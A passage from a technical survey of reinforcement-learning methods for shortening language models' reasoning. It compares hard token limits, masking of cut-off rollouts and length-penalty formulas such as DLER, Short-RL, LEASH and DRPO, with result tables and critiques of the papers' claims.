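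This is the better choice if the limit only saves computation during training and users will let the model write as much as it needs. If the limit will also apply in use, 27% of the policy's answers are correct instead of 35%.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* compares giving cut-off rollouts zero reward with masking them before or after computing advantages, all at an 8,000-token limit. When the trainer masked before computing advantages, the share of cut-off rollouts rose and overall training accuracy fell, while accuracy among finished rollouts improved. When it masked afterwards, overall accuracy rose, but accuracy among finished rollouts dropped early in training, as it did under zero reward. The developers chose zero reward because it saved tokens and did not prevent later gains when they raised the limit.

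Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, observed a more extreme result with PPO, the older method that trains a second model to predict the reward. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they masked cut-off rollouts in the updates to both models, the reward among finished rollouts rose while the share of cut-off rollouts approached 100%. They prove for an idealized case that this kind of masking maximizes the average reward among finished rollouts, so finishing less often carries no penalty. When GRPO masks cut-off rollouts before computing the advantages, it also compares each finished rollout with the mean of the finished rollouts, so it should carry the same risk.

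The best of the three runs masked cut-off rollouts only when updating the policy and let the second model learn from all of them. This resembles masking after computing the advantages in GRPO, because unfinished rollouts still count as failures in the comparison. The run was still unstable near step 160, when cut-off rollouts surged and reward dropped. In the run without any masking, reward collapsed repeatedly.

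Which treatment works better may depend on the length of the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that masking helped in a first training stage at 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, training without it gave better results and shorter outputs. A short limit probably cuts off many rollouts that would have succeeded, so penalizing them adds noise. A rollout that hasn't finished after 32,000 tokens is more likely to be repeating itself without making progress.

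### Tightening the limit in rounds

The Skywork developers started with a short limit and raised it, whereas Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, lowered the limit to make already trained reasoning models use fewer tokens. They trained with GRPO on 2,470 competition problems, at a limit of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000. They stated the limit in the prompt and gave zero reward to any rollout without a correct answer inside it.

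For comparison, they trained the same models with a 2,000-token limit from the start. Every test allowed up to 32,768 tokens. The averages below cover AIME24 and three other sets of math problems.

| Model and training | AIME24 accuracy (%) | AIME24 tokens | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, original | 29.4 | 15,484 | 56.8 | 10,355 |
| Limit of 2,000 at once | 27.0 | 7,574 | 56.9 | 4,650 |
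| Limit tightened in rounds | 27.1 | 5,631 | 57.4 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, original | 40.3 | 9,463 | 65.7 | 5,914 |
| Limit of 2,000 at once | 33.3 | 5,528 | 61.7 | 3,429 |
| Limit tightened in rounds | 36.5 | 5,301 | 63.2 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B, original | 78.8 | 13,822 | 85.6 | 8,763 |
| Limit of 2,000 at once | 73.3 | 8,232 | 82.7 | 4,824 |
| Limit tightened in rounds | 72.5 | 7,631 | 82.4 | 4,494 |

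Hou and colleagues say in their summary that the first model halved its reasoning on AIME24 with a 2% drop in accuracy. In their table, tightening the token limit immediately already achieved this, and tightening it in rounds cut the output by 64% with about the same loss of two percentage points.

Gradual tightening helped both small models. By the time the limit reaches 2,000 tokens, the policy has already learned to write less, so fewer groups end up without a finished rollout. The gradual versions also went through three rounds of training instead of one, which may account for some of their lead. Tightening in rounds did not help QwQ-32B. Hou and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped steeply once its outputs fell below a certain length.

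The rule for choosing checkpoints also affects these figures. From each run, Hou and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the shortest outputs among those that retained at least 90% of the original accuracy on the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems. A stricter accuracy threshold might have selected checkpoints with longer outputs and higher accuracy.

After training with a 2,000-token limit, the smallest model still wrote an average of 5,631 tokens per AIME24 problem. Hou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it can still reason at length when a problem is hard. Another possible explanation is that rollouts on the hardest training problems almost always reached the limit. Those groups of rollouts would then have produced no update, and the model would have shortened its reasoning on hard problems only by generalizing from easier ones.

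On a model with seven billion parameters, a gradual length penalty and the 4,000-token limit both averaged 75.8% accuracy with just under 5,900 tokens.

### Three optimization problems identified in DLER

Earlier attempts to train with a hard limit often reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that poor optimization caused this, not the cutoff itself. They trained the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on about 40,000 competition problems, with a limit of 4,000 tokens and zero reward for responses that exceeded it. Each step used 512 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt. Their recipe, DLER, corrects three problems in GRPO.

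**Biased advantages.** A cutoff makes rewards noisier because small differences in length can determine whether a good solution gets a reward of 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues report that the average reward variance per prompt before training was higher at a limit of 4,000 tokens (0.40) than at 16,000 (0.29). These figures probably use a different scale, since the variance of 0/1 rewards cannot exceed 0.27 in a group of 16.

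GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can give a chance success a very large weight. If one rollout in 16 finishes with the right answer, its advantage is +3.87. If eight do, each gets +1.00. A lucky guess on a problem that the policy cannot finish therefore has almost four times the influence of a correct answer on a problem of medium difficulty. On an easy problem, one cut-off rollout grouped with 15 correct ones gets −3.87.

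DLER still subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Before both are divided by this number, the two correct answers have values of +0.94 and +0.50, so the lucky guess has less than twice the weight of the other. With ordinary GRPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME24 kept falling during training. With the batch-wise version, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and was around 3% higher than with GRPO at a similar output length.

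Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that noisier rewards make advantages more biased. Its last step depends on the average of one divided by the standard deviation growing with the noise, but that average shrinks. The comparison between the two training runs is better evidence.

The policy's entropy collapsed, meaning that it settled on a narrow set of responses. Liu and colleagues trace this to the clipping rule, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% in an update. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Only about 1% of tokens hit the clipping limits, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which the model uses to start a new line of reasoning.

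The remedy is to raise the upper clipping threshold from 20% to 28% and leave the lower one at 20%. With this change, entropy fell at first and then rose again instead of vanishing.

At the start of training, nearly half of the groups received no reward, and later about 40% contained only correct answers. Neither kind of group produces an update, but both lower the batch's standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages in the remaining groups. In a run that kept these groups, outputs settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on easy prompts.

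DLER uses dynamic sampling, which discards every group with uniform rewards and samples new prompts until the batch is full. With this technique, output length dropped quickly and later grew again towards the limit. Harder problems enter the batch as the policy learns to finish them. Problems that it never finishes stay out, so dynamic sampling makes the batch more informative but does not guarantee that the policy learns from the hardest prompts.

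Liu and colleagues added the three remedies one after another, with dynamic sampling last. The run that kept uniform groups therefore lacked only dynamic sampling, and comparing it with the full recipe shows how dynamic sampling affects entropy and output length. They did not run the full recipe without just batch-wise normalization or just the higher clipping threshold, so the separate contributions of these two remedies to the final result remain uncertain.

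### How much accuracy DLER recovered

The complete recipe cut output by 69% and 77% and raised accuracy on all five mathematics benchmarks, of which the table shows three.

| Model | MATH (%) | AIME24 (%) | Olympiad (%) | Average tokens, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 84.3 | 29.8 | 44.1 | 10,499 |
| 1.5B, DLER | 87.0 | 34.4 | 48.3 | 2,466 |
| 1.5B, difficulty-aware DLER | 86.7 | 34.4 | 48.7 | 2,106 |
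| 7B, original | 93.6 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 7,747 |
| 7B, DLER | 94.2 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 2,405 |
| 7B, difficulty-aware DLER | 94.2 | 53.9 | 61.2 | 2,167 |

The difficulty-aware version adds 150 training steps in which the limit depends on how many of a prompt's rollouts are correct. Prompts that the policy usually solves get 2,000 tokens, and the others keep 4,000. This cut token use by another 10% to 15% but lowered the larger model's AIME24 score by 1.7 points. Liu and colleagues also combined their recipe with several gradual length penalties, which changed the balance between accuracy and length but did not improve it.

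Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently tested the released 7B model in *Anti-Length Shift* and got less favourable results. It scored 50.6% on AIME24, compared with 55.1% for the original, and 33.6% on the 2025 AIME problems, which Liu and colleagues had not used, compared with 39.9%. It matched or slightly exceeded the original on two easier sets. Wu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their prompt and sampling settings may have differed, but losses of 4.5 and 6.3 points are hard to reconcile with a full recovery on the hardest problems.

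Liu and colleagues' results also indicate that the model's attempts at a problem had become less varied. On AIME24, a single attempt succeeded about equally often for both models, but the original 7B model solved 83.3% of problems within 16 attempts and the DLER model solved 75.2%. The DLER model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%, but generating them in parallel took 85 seconds, compared with 221 seconds for the original's 16 longer attempts. The DLER model is therefore the better choice when time matters most and a program can pick out the correct attempt, but it is less useful when the number of attempts is fixed.

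The two starting models had learned from example solutions but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning often raises the accuracy of such models, which can hide a loss caused by the limit. When Liu and colleagues applied DLER with a 6,000-token limit to a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, accuracy on AIME24 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They blame the public training data, which may have been too easy for this model.

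They recovered the lost accuracy without more training. They took the difference between the trained and original weights, kept the largest 25% of the changes, multiplied them by 0.7 and added them to the original weights. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME24 and still used 46% fewer tokens on average than the original.

### Cutting only unusually long rollouts

A fixed limit shortens outputs on both hard and easy problems. Wu and colleagues' method, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, applies an additional cutoff only on problems that the policy already solves every time. They observed that outputs on these problems grow longer during ordinary training, even though a group in which every answer is correct produces no update. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on both hard and easy problems, so a habit that is useful on hard problems had apparently spread to easy ones.

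When all the rollouts of a prompt are correct, the trainer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their lengths and sets a cutoff at

T = μ + 3σ

If a rollout exceeds T by at least 32 tokens, the method cuts it to T tokens and scores it again. Suppose that 31 of 32 correct rollouts have 1,000 tokens and one has 3,000. The mean is 1,062 and the standard deviation is 348, so T is 2,106, three standard deviations above the mean. The long rollout loses its last 894 tokens, including its answer, and now earns zero reward. Its advantage becomes −5.57, and that of each other rollout becomes +0.18. Without the cut, all 32 rollouts would have earned the same reward and had zero advantage, so the cut is what makes training discourage the very long solution.

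The method needs fairly large groups. In a group of n rollouts, no value can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, so with ten or fewer rollouts none can exceed the three-standard-deviation cutoff. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per group. Lowering the multiplier from 3 would allow smaller groups, but training collapsed at multipliers of 1 and 2.

The method affected fewer than 0.5% of rollouts but still reduced the policy's entropy, so Wu and colleagues added a KL penalty on the tokens most responsible for the drop. They also sampled extra prompts to replace groups in which every rollout received the same reward. The table gives results for the 1.5B model with one part removed at a time.

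| Version | AIME24 accuracy (%) | AIME24 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.0 | 15,498 |
| Complete method | 52.2 | 5,151 |
| No outlier truncation | 51.5 | 6,879 |
| Outlier truncation in all groups | 47.8 | 5,071 |
| No KL penalty | 47.9 | 6,057 |
| No extra sampling | 48.9 | 5,637 |

Outlier truncation cut the output by a quarter without lowering accuracy. Most of the shortening, from 15,498 to 6,879 tokens, occurred in a run without it that still had an ordinary hard limit of about 8,000 tokens. Almost all of the accuracy gain also came from the rest of the training. Applying the cutoff to every group lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and saved hardly any tokens, which supports exempting problems that the policy does not yet solve reliably.

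### The same recipe at two limits

Wu and colleagues also trained each model with a hard limit of about 4,000 tokens. This comparison tests Liu and colleagues' claim more directly than their own experiments, because it changes the limit while keeping the recipe the same. The table gives accuracy on AIME24, with the average number of tokens in parentheses.

| Model | Original | Limit of 4,000 | Limit of 8,000 |
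|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.0% (15,498) | 43.1% (3,342) | 52.2% (5,151) |
| 7B | 55.1% (13,088) | 54.8% (2,958) | 62.6% (4,903) |
| 32B | 72.4% (10,299) | 65.3% (2,622) | 73.2% (4,151) |

The tighter limit lowered accuracy by 7.8 to 9.1 points at every model size, but by less than one point on MATH-500, an easier set. A good recipe can therefore bring a 7B model back to its original accuracy at 4,000 tokens, as Liu and colleagues reported, but the limit still keeps it well below what the same training achieves with a looser one. The 32B model did not regain even its original accuracy at the tighter limit. Comparing the trained model only with its starting point misses this loss, and measuring it requires a second run with a looser limit.

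## Adding a length penalty to the reward

A length penalty gives the shorter of two correct answers a higher reward even when both fit within the hard limit, so it can keep shortening outputs long after they have all stopped reaching that limit. Its effect on quality depends on which rollouts it penalises, when it begins during training, and how strong it is compared with the reward for a correct answer.

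### Penalty formulas

In the formulas below, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is the number of tokens in the rollout. The simplest penalty charges every rollout at the same rate β:

r = c − βℓ

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) lists among its baselines a milder length penalty from DAPO, which starts above a second threshold somewhat below the hard limit and grows with length from there. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) describes a variant called ALP, which multiplies the penalty by the share of correct answers in the group, or by 1/G if there are none. Prompts that the policy rarely solves therefore carry a smaller penalty.

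The developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 compared each rollout with the shortest and the longest in its group. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, give the length term as

λ_i = 0.5 − (ℓ_i − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

A correct answer receives λ_i on top of its other reward. A wrong answer receives λ_i only if λ_i is negative, so it can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short.

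Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only correct answers:

r = c · (1 − α · sigmoid((ℓ − μ)/s))

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers to the same prompt. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With α below 1, even the longest correct answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

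Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length n in the prompt and train the policy to meet it. Their model L1-Exact loses reward for missing the target in either direction, while L1-Max treats the target as an upper bound:

L1-Exact: r = c − α|n − ℓ|

L1-Max: r = c · clip(α(n − ℓ) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The table applies these formulas to a group with two correct and two wrong answers. It uses a β of 0.1 per thousand tokens, an α of 0.2 for Arora and Zanette's formula, and a target of 2,000 tokens with an α of 0.0003 for L1.

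| Penalty | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 4,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rollout | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| ALP | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Kimi | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| L1-Exact | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| L1-Max | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Arora and Zanette's formula and L1-Max give all wrong answers the same reward. L1-Max can also reduce a correct answer's reward to zero, which at this α happens when the answer exceeds the target by 1,667 tokens or more.

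### Training a policy to meet a target length

Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview for 700 steps with the L1-Exact reward, drawing a new target length between 100 and 4,000 tokens for each prompt. Average output length then came within about 3% of the target on mathematics but was off by 20% to 40% on other subjects. L1-Exact scored about 1% below the same starting model trained at a 4,000-token context without a target, and most of the gap was on AIME problems. Another 120 steps with the L1-Max reward produced a model that scored as well as the one trained without a target.

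Training L1-Exact for 500 more steps reduced its root-mean-square error in matching target lengths on mathematics from 18.4% to 10.0%. But performance dropped slightly at high token ranges, which Aggarwal and Welleck show in a graph without giving figures. They suspect that a stricter policy has less freedom to write more when a problem is hard. If so, some of the earlier error was useful, and a designer who measures only how well outputs match their targets would not notice that removing it hurt performance.

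### Why the shortest wrong answer gets the largest advantage

In a GRPO group with no correct answer, such as four wrong answers of between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, a small length penalty has the same effect as a large one. Keeping the penalty small compared with the reward for a correct answer therefore doesn't make it harmless.

| Length of wrong answer | Reward at 0.1 per thousand tokens | Reward at 0.001 per thousand tokens | Advantage at either rate | Advantage under L1-Exact, target 3,000 |
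|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 | −0.001 | +1.34 | −1.41 |
| 2,000 | −0.2 | −0.002 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 3,000 | −0.3 | −0.003 | −0.45 | +1.41 |
| 4,000 | −0.4 | −0.004 | −1.34 | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty coefficient, so the shortest wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.34 with either coefficient. The update reinforces that answer about as strongly as it would a correct answer in an ordinary group, even though it is better only in being shorter. The division also cancels ALP's reduction of the penalty on hard prompts, because ALP scales the penalty by the same factor for every rollout in the group.

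One correct answer in the group changes this, because most of the standard deviation then comes from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. If half of a group is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so at the lower rate the advantages of wrong answers with 1,000 and 4,000 tokens differ by only 0.006, compared with 2.68 in the group without a correct answer.

Groups without a correct answer become more common as accuracy falls. With 16 rollouts per group, 2.8% of groups have no correct answer when each rollout has a 20% chance of success, 19% when the chance is 10%, and 44% when it is 5%. A policy that has cut its reasoning too far solves fewer problems, so more of its groups reward cutting it further.

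L1-Exact also applies a length term to wrong answers, but it reinforces the answer closest to the target length, as the last column of the table shows, so it stops favoring shorter answers once they reach the target. Aggarwal and Welleck trained with this reward for 1,200 steps in total and report no collapse.

Giving every wrong answer the same reward removes the problem, because a group without a correct answer then produces no update. A trainer can also discard such groups, but it has to select them by correctness, since their answers differ in length and a filter for identical rewards would miss them. DLER, which attributes lost accuracy to poor optimization, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and this restores the coefficient's influence. With a batch standard deviation of 0.5, the shortest answer's advantage would be 0.30 at the higher rate and 0.003 at the lower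 one.

The same cancellation occurs when every answer in a group is correct, which happens in 44% of groups of 16 at 95% accuracy. The pressure to shorten is less harmful at first, because the shortest answer solved the problem. But it continues no matter how short the answers become, as long as their lengths differ.

### Does the reward for wrong answers cause collapse?

In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) identify length penalties on wrong answers as the main cause of collapse. They trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, on about 15,000 mathematics problems, changing only the reward between runs. By their count, all eight methods with a continuous length term for wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six without such a term.

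The table shows results on MATH-500 after 1,200 steps, or 1,000 for the correctness-only run. The second column follows from the formulas in Lee and colleagues' paper. L is the token limit.

| Reward | Among wrong answers, the formula favours | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | 88.8 | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | neither | 88.8 | 4,091 |
| Penalty on every rollout, c − 0.3ℓ/L | short ones | 68.0 | 561 |
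| GRPO-LEAD: e^(−ℓ/L) if correct, −1 if wrong | neither | 55.8 | 1,005 |
| ReCut: 1/ℓ if correct, −1/ℓ if wrong | long ones | 65.6 | 943 |
| Fixed bonus for short correct answers, run 1 | neither | 84.4 | 2,255 |
| Fixed bonus for short correct answers, run 2 | neither | 59.6 | 591 |
| ACOER, their own method | neither | 88.4 | 2,134 |

The run that applied the penalty to every rollout fits their explanation. Its accuracy was still 86.8% at step 400 and then fell to 68.0%. GRPO-LEAD does not fit, because it collapsed even though it gives every wrong answer the same reward. ReCut also collapsed, although its formula penalises short wrong answers more than long ones.

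Lee and colleagues consider another experiment their cleanest test. They kept a bonus of 0.3(1 − ℓ/L) for correct answers and added a length term, weighted at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, for wrong ones. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of tokens in parentheses.

| Step | No term, run 1 | No term, run 2 | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.8% (2,778) | 87.8% (2,879) | 88.0% (3,366) | 86.8% (3,874) |
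| 600 | 88.0% (3,937) | 80.6% (1,634) | 76.0% (1,598) | 83.8% (1,823) | 87.6% (2,912) |
| 800 | 87.0% (2,977) | 67.8% (970) | 65.4% (1,005) | 62.8% (832) | 82.8% (1,812) |
| 1,200 | 84.4% (2,255) | 59.6% (591) | 65.8% (901) | 61.8% (991) | 66.2% (1,453) |

All three weights led to collapse, even the smallest, as one would expect if normalisation cancels the coefficient. But the printed term for a wrong answer is −β(1 − ℓ/L), which penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, whereas the theoretical argument assumes a penalty of −βℓ. The results suggest that the printed formula is not a misprint. At steps 400 and 600, outputs were longer at higher weights, and the run with the highest weight was the last to collapse. A term that favours long wrong answers would have this effect.

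The second run without the term also closely matched the run at 0.01 until step 800. The bonus for short correct answers may have caused both to collapse. If such a bonus had a 50% chance of causing collapse in each run, all three weighted runs would still collapse one time in eight. A run that penalised length only in wrong answers would separate the two causes.

No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87, and Lee and colleagues' own formula gives exactly 1 for a group of two, so their further claim that advantages grow without bound as the lengths in a group become similar is wrong. The cancelled coefficient is still sufficient reason to leave wrong answers out of the penalty, but the second run without the term shows that doing so does not prevent collapse.

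Even the run they call stable lost accuracy on harder problems. Its score fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and from 9 to 3 correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2025.

### Penalising only the problems that the policy solves

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, observed a collapse with a penalty that also seems to have applied only to correct answers. They used Arora and Zanette's formula with an α of 0.2 to train Qwen3-8B, which already averaged 81.9% on five benchmarks. They selected mathematics problems that the model solved in two to six of eight attempts. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 training steps.

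GRPO-λ ranks the groups in each batch by their share of correct answers and applies the length penalty only to the top fifth, about 26 of 128 groups. Answers in the other groups receive 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. After the same number of training steps, the model with the penalty on every group averaged 68.5% accuracy, while the GRPO-λ model averaged 83.4% with outputs about half as long as the original model's.

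Most of that gap came from difficult problems. With the penalty on every group, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 74.1% to 32.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, outputs shrank from 2,370 tokens to 250 but accuracy dropped only from 95.4% to 94.6%, so testing only on easy problems would not have revealed the collapse.

Stopping early would have avoided most of the damage. An earlier checkpoint from the run that applied the penalty to every group averaged 81.9% with outputs at 55% of their original length, only 1.5 points below GRPO-λ.

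GRPO-λ also weakens the penalty overall, since four fifths of the groups don't receive it, and the slower shortening that results could explain some of its stability. But on the AMC 2023 competition problems, it needed about 5,000 tokens to reach 94% accuracy, compared with about 7,000 for the penalty on every group, so it did more than delay the same decline. A run that penalised a random fifth of the groups would measure how much the choice of groups contributes.

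The rule sets no minimum accuracy, so the best fifth of a policy's groups would receive the penalty even if the policy failed on most problems. A designer who wants to apply the penalty only after the policy reaches a certain accuracy has to add that condition.

### Allowing some excess length

Yuan and colleagues applied Kimi's length penalty from the first training step while training Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles. Outputs soon became very short, accuracy became unstable or fell, and the policy tried fewer different lines of reasoning. Kimi's developers had used the penalty only in a later stage of training, because applying it early could do harm.

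Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Short-RL, changes Kimi's penalty in three ways:

- Wrong answers get no length term, and only correct answers count when the trainer looks for the shortest and longest.
- A correct answer within a set number of tokens of the shortest one gets the full bonus of 0.5. For the puzzles this tolerance was 200 tokens.
- If the share of correct answers in a batch falls more than 5 percentage points below its highest value so far, the penalty is off for that batch.

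The tolerance removes the pressure to shorten answers when the correct answers in a group have similar lengths. Suppose four correct answers have 600, 650, 700 and 750 tokens. Kimi's formula again gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as if their lengths differed by thousands of tokens. Short-RL gives all four the same reward, so the group produces no update.

Yuan and colleagues describe the last rule as waiting until training is stable. The formula turns the penalty off when accuracy drops, but does not require accuracy to reach any particular level. Accuracy in the first batch is by definition the highest so far, so the penalty can be on from the start. They report that the penalty was often off early in training, presumably because accuracy fluctuated.

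They compared Short-RL with other methods on the puzzles and in three existing training pipelines for mathematics. The table gives accuracy on the puzzles and, for one of these pipelines (DeepScaleR), average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Puzzles (%) | Tokens during training | Tokens at the end | Mathematics (%) | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 79 | 1,477 | 2,632 | 47.2 | 3,072 |
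| Kimi's penalty, later stage | 82 | 1,477 | 763 | 46.8 | 1,678 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 68 | 772 | 843 | 35.5 | 1,537 |
| ThinkPrune | 76 | 832 | 793 | 45.8 | 1,621 |
| Short-RL | 93 | 889 | 535 | 48.0 | 1,700 |

The training figure for Kimi's penalty covers only the first stage, which ran without the penalty. The method therefore saved no compute in that stage, although the final model takes less compute to use. Short-RL reduced average length during training by 40% on the puzzles, and by 33%, 11% and 21% in the three mathematics pipelines.

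In mathematics, Short-RL shortened outputs by 45% and scored less than one point above training without a penalty, compared with a gain of 14 points on the puzzles. The comparison with ThinkPrune is less informative because Yuan and colleagues describe their version of it as a smooth, cosine-shaped reward, while Hou and colleagues trained the original with a hard cutoff.

### Adjusting the strength during training

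A fixed coefficient can be too weak while outputs are long and too strong once they are short. Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, adjusts the weight of the bonus for short correct answers according to accuracy. The weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at each update, but shrinks by 5% instead if average accuracy has fallen by 2 points or more over the last 100 steps. ACOER also compares each answer's length with 85% of a running average of the lengths of correct answers, rather than with the fixed token limit.

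At step 1,200, ACOER had shortened outputs on MATH-500 by 62% with almost no change in overall accuracy, but accuracy on the hardest of the five difficulty levels fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These figures come from one run of one small model, and the main comparison does not test the adjustable weight and the running average separately. The bonus formula as printed also takes the logarithm of a negative number once an answer is more than about 2% longer than the running average, so implementations need to add a lower bound.

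Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, adjust the strength according to length. The designer sets a target T, and the reward is

r = clip(±1 − λ · max(0, ℓ/T − 1), −1, 1)

with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. After each step, the trainer adds to λ a small multiple of the relative amount by which average length exceeds T. With a target of 4,000, an average of 9,000 and a step size of 0.005, λ rises by 0.005 × 1.25, or about 0.006. When the average is below the target, λ falls, but never below zero. *LACONIC* (2026) updates its penalty strength in the same way but charges length differently in the reward.

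Wrong answers already have the lowest possible reward, so the clipping exempts them from the length penalty. Correct answers shorter than the target get no bonus. Both features protect against the incentives described above, but the rule for λ does not depend on accuracy, so the penalty would keep growing if accuracy collapsed while outputs were still too long.

In the run with a target of 4,000 tokens, λ peaked around step 150 and was near zero by step 450. Average length in training settled near 2,000 tokens. Once λ is zero, the method cannot lengthen outputs again, so it enforces an upper bound but does not hold the average at the target.

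Li and colleagues trained each model with a constant λ and with the adjusted one. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, with token counts in parentheses.

| Model and target | Original | Constant λ | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% (15,727) | 31.5% (6,635) | 33.9% (5,873) |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 73.5% (15,953) | 74.6% (14,428) |
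| 4B, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% (19,553) | 69.9% (12,072) | 70.1% (12,042) |

Adjusting λ helped in the first two settings and made almost no difference in the third, where both versions lost more than five points. On science and general-knowledge questions, the 4B model did better with a constant λ at the looser target (71.2%, against 70.4% with an adjusted λ) but worse at the tighter one (67.5% against 69.3%).

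The method's main attraction is that it should save the designer from tuning the penalty. The experiments support this only weakly, because Li and colleagues report only one constant penalty for each setting, and another might have matched the adjusted version. The adjustment also has its own parameter, a step size, which for the 4B model was ten times larger at the tighter target than at the looser one.

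### Keeping the signal for correct answers positive

A large penalty can push a correct answer's reward below its group's average. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRPO* that this is why length penalties reduce accuracy. Their example has three correct answers, of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and three wrong ones. Arora and Zanette's formula gives the correct answers rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The group's mean reward is 0.255, so the longest correct answer has a normalized advantage of −0.18 and the update discourages it.

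Those rewards correspond to an α of 1, the largest possible penalty. At 0.2, the highest value tested for this method, the rewards are 0.95, 0.92 and 0.84, and the longest correct answer keeps an advantage of +0.86. But in a group with only correct answers, the longer ones fall below the mean reward at any α. With moderate penalties, the problem therefore arises mainly on prompts that the policy almost always solves, where shorter answers are least likely to do harm.

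DRPO gives each correct answer a weight that depends on its length, and normalises the weights among the correct answers only:

w_i = e^((1 − ℓ_i/C)/λ) / mean of the same expression over the correct answers

C is the maximum length. The update raises the average log-probability of the correct answers according to these weights and lowers that of wrong answers regardless of length. A smaller λ favours short answers more strongly. With C at 8,000, the three correct answers in the example get these weights:

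| Length | Weight at λ = 0.5 | Weight at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.21 | 1.86 |
| 2,500 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 4,000 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Every weight is positive, but at λ = 0.1 the longest answer has less than a tenth of the weight of the shortest. The longest answer's probability can still fall, because the update raises the others more and all probabilities must sum to 1.

Compared with the same training method without a length reward, DRPO cut a 1.5B model's answers on GSM8K from 1,563 tokens to 356, a reduction of 77%, and lowered its performance by 1.1%. Performance fell more on harder problems. Averaged over four difficulty levels, DRPO shortened a 7B model's answers by 51% and lowered performance by 2.6%, while Arora and Zanette's method shortened them by 38% and lowered performance by 7.1%. Training and testing both used a limit of about 8,000 tokens, so these results do not cover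 problems that need longer solutions.

DRPO also replaces GRPO's objective with DisCO, which has no clipping and constrains drift from the previous policy differently. Li and colleagues compared each method with its own version without a length reward, which removes the general advantage of a better objective from the comparison. But DisCO might work better with a length reward for reasons unrelated to the separate weights. Keeping GRPO and normalising only the length term among correct answers would test their effect more directly.

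### Which methods trained under equal conditions

All five recent remedies have at least one comparison in which only the method changed, but the range of competitors varies.

| Remedy | Competitors trained under the same settings | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO-λ | No penalty; penalty on every group | – |
| Short-RL | No penalty; Arora and Zanette; ThinkPrune | Kimi's penalty, after an additional training stage |
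| ACOER | No penalty; fixed bonus; penalty on every rollout; GRPO-LEAD; ReCut | – |
| LEASH | Constant λ | Models released by other groups |
| DRPO | Arora and Zanette; ALP; a penalty relative to the shortest past correct answer | Models released by other groups |

None of these studies trained models with two of the five remedies side by side. Their percentages are not comparable either, because the models, token limits and test problems differ. LEASH's 63% reduction is measured against an original model that averaged almost 16,000 tokens, while DRPO's 77% is measured against a trained model that averaged about 1,600.

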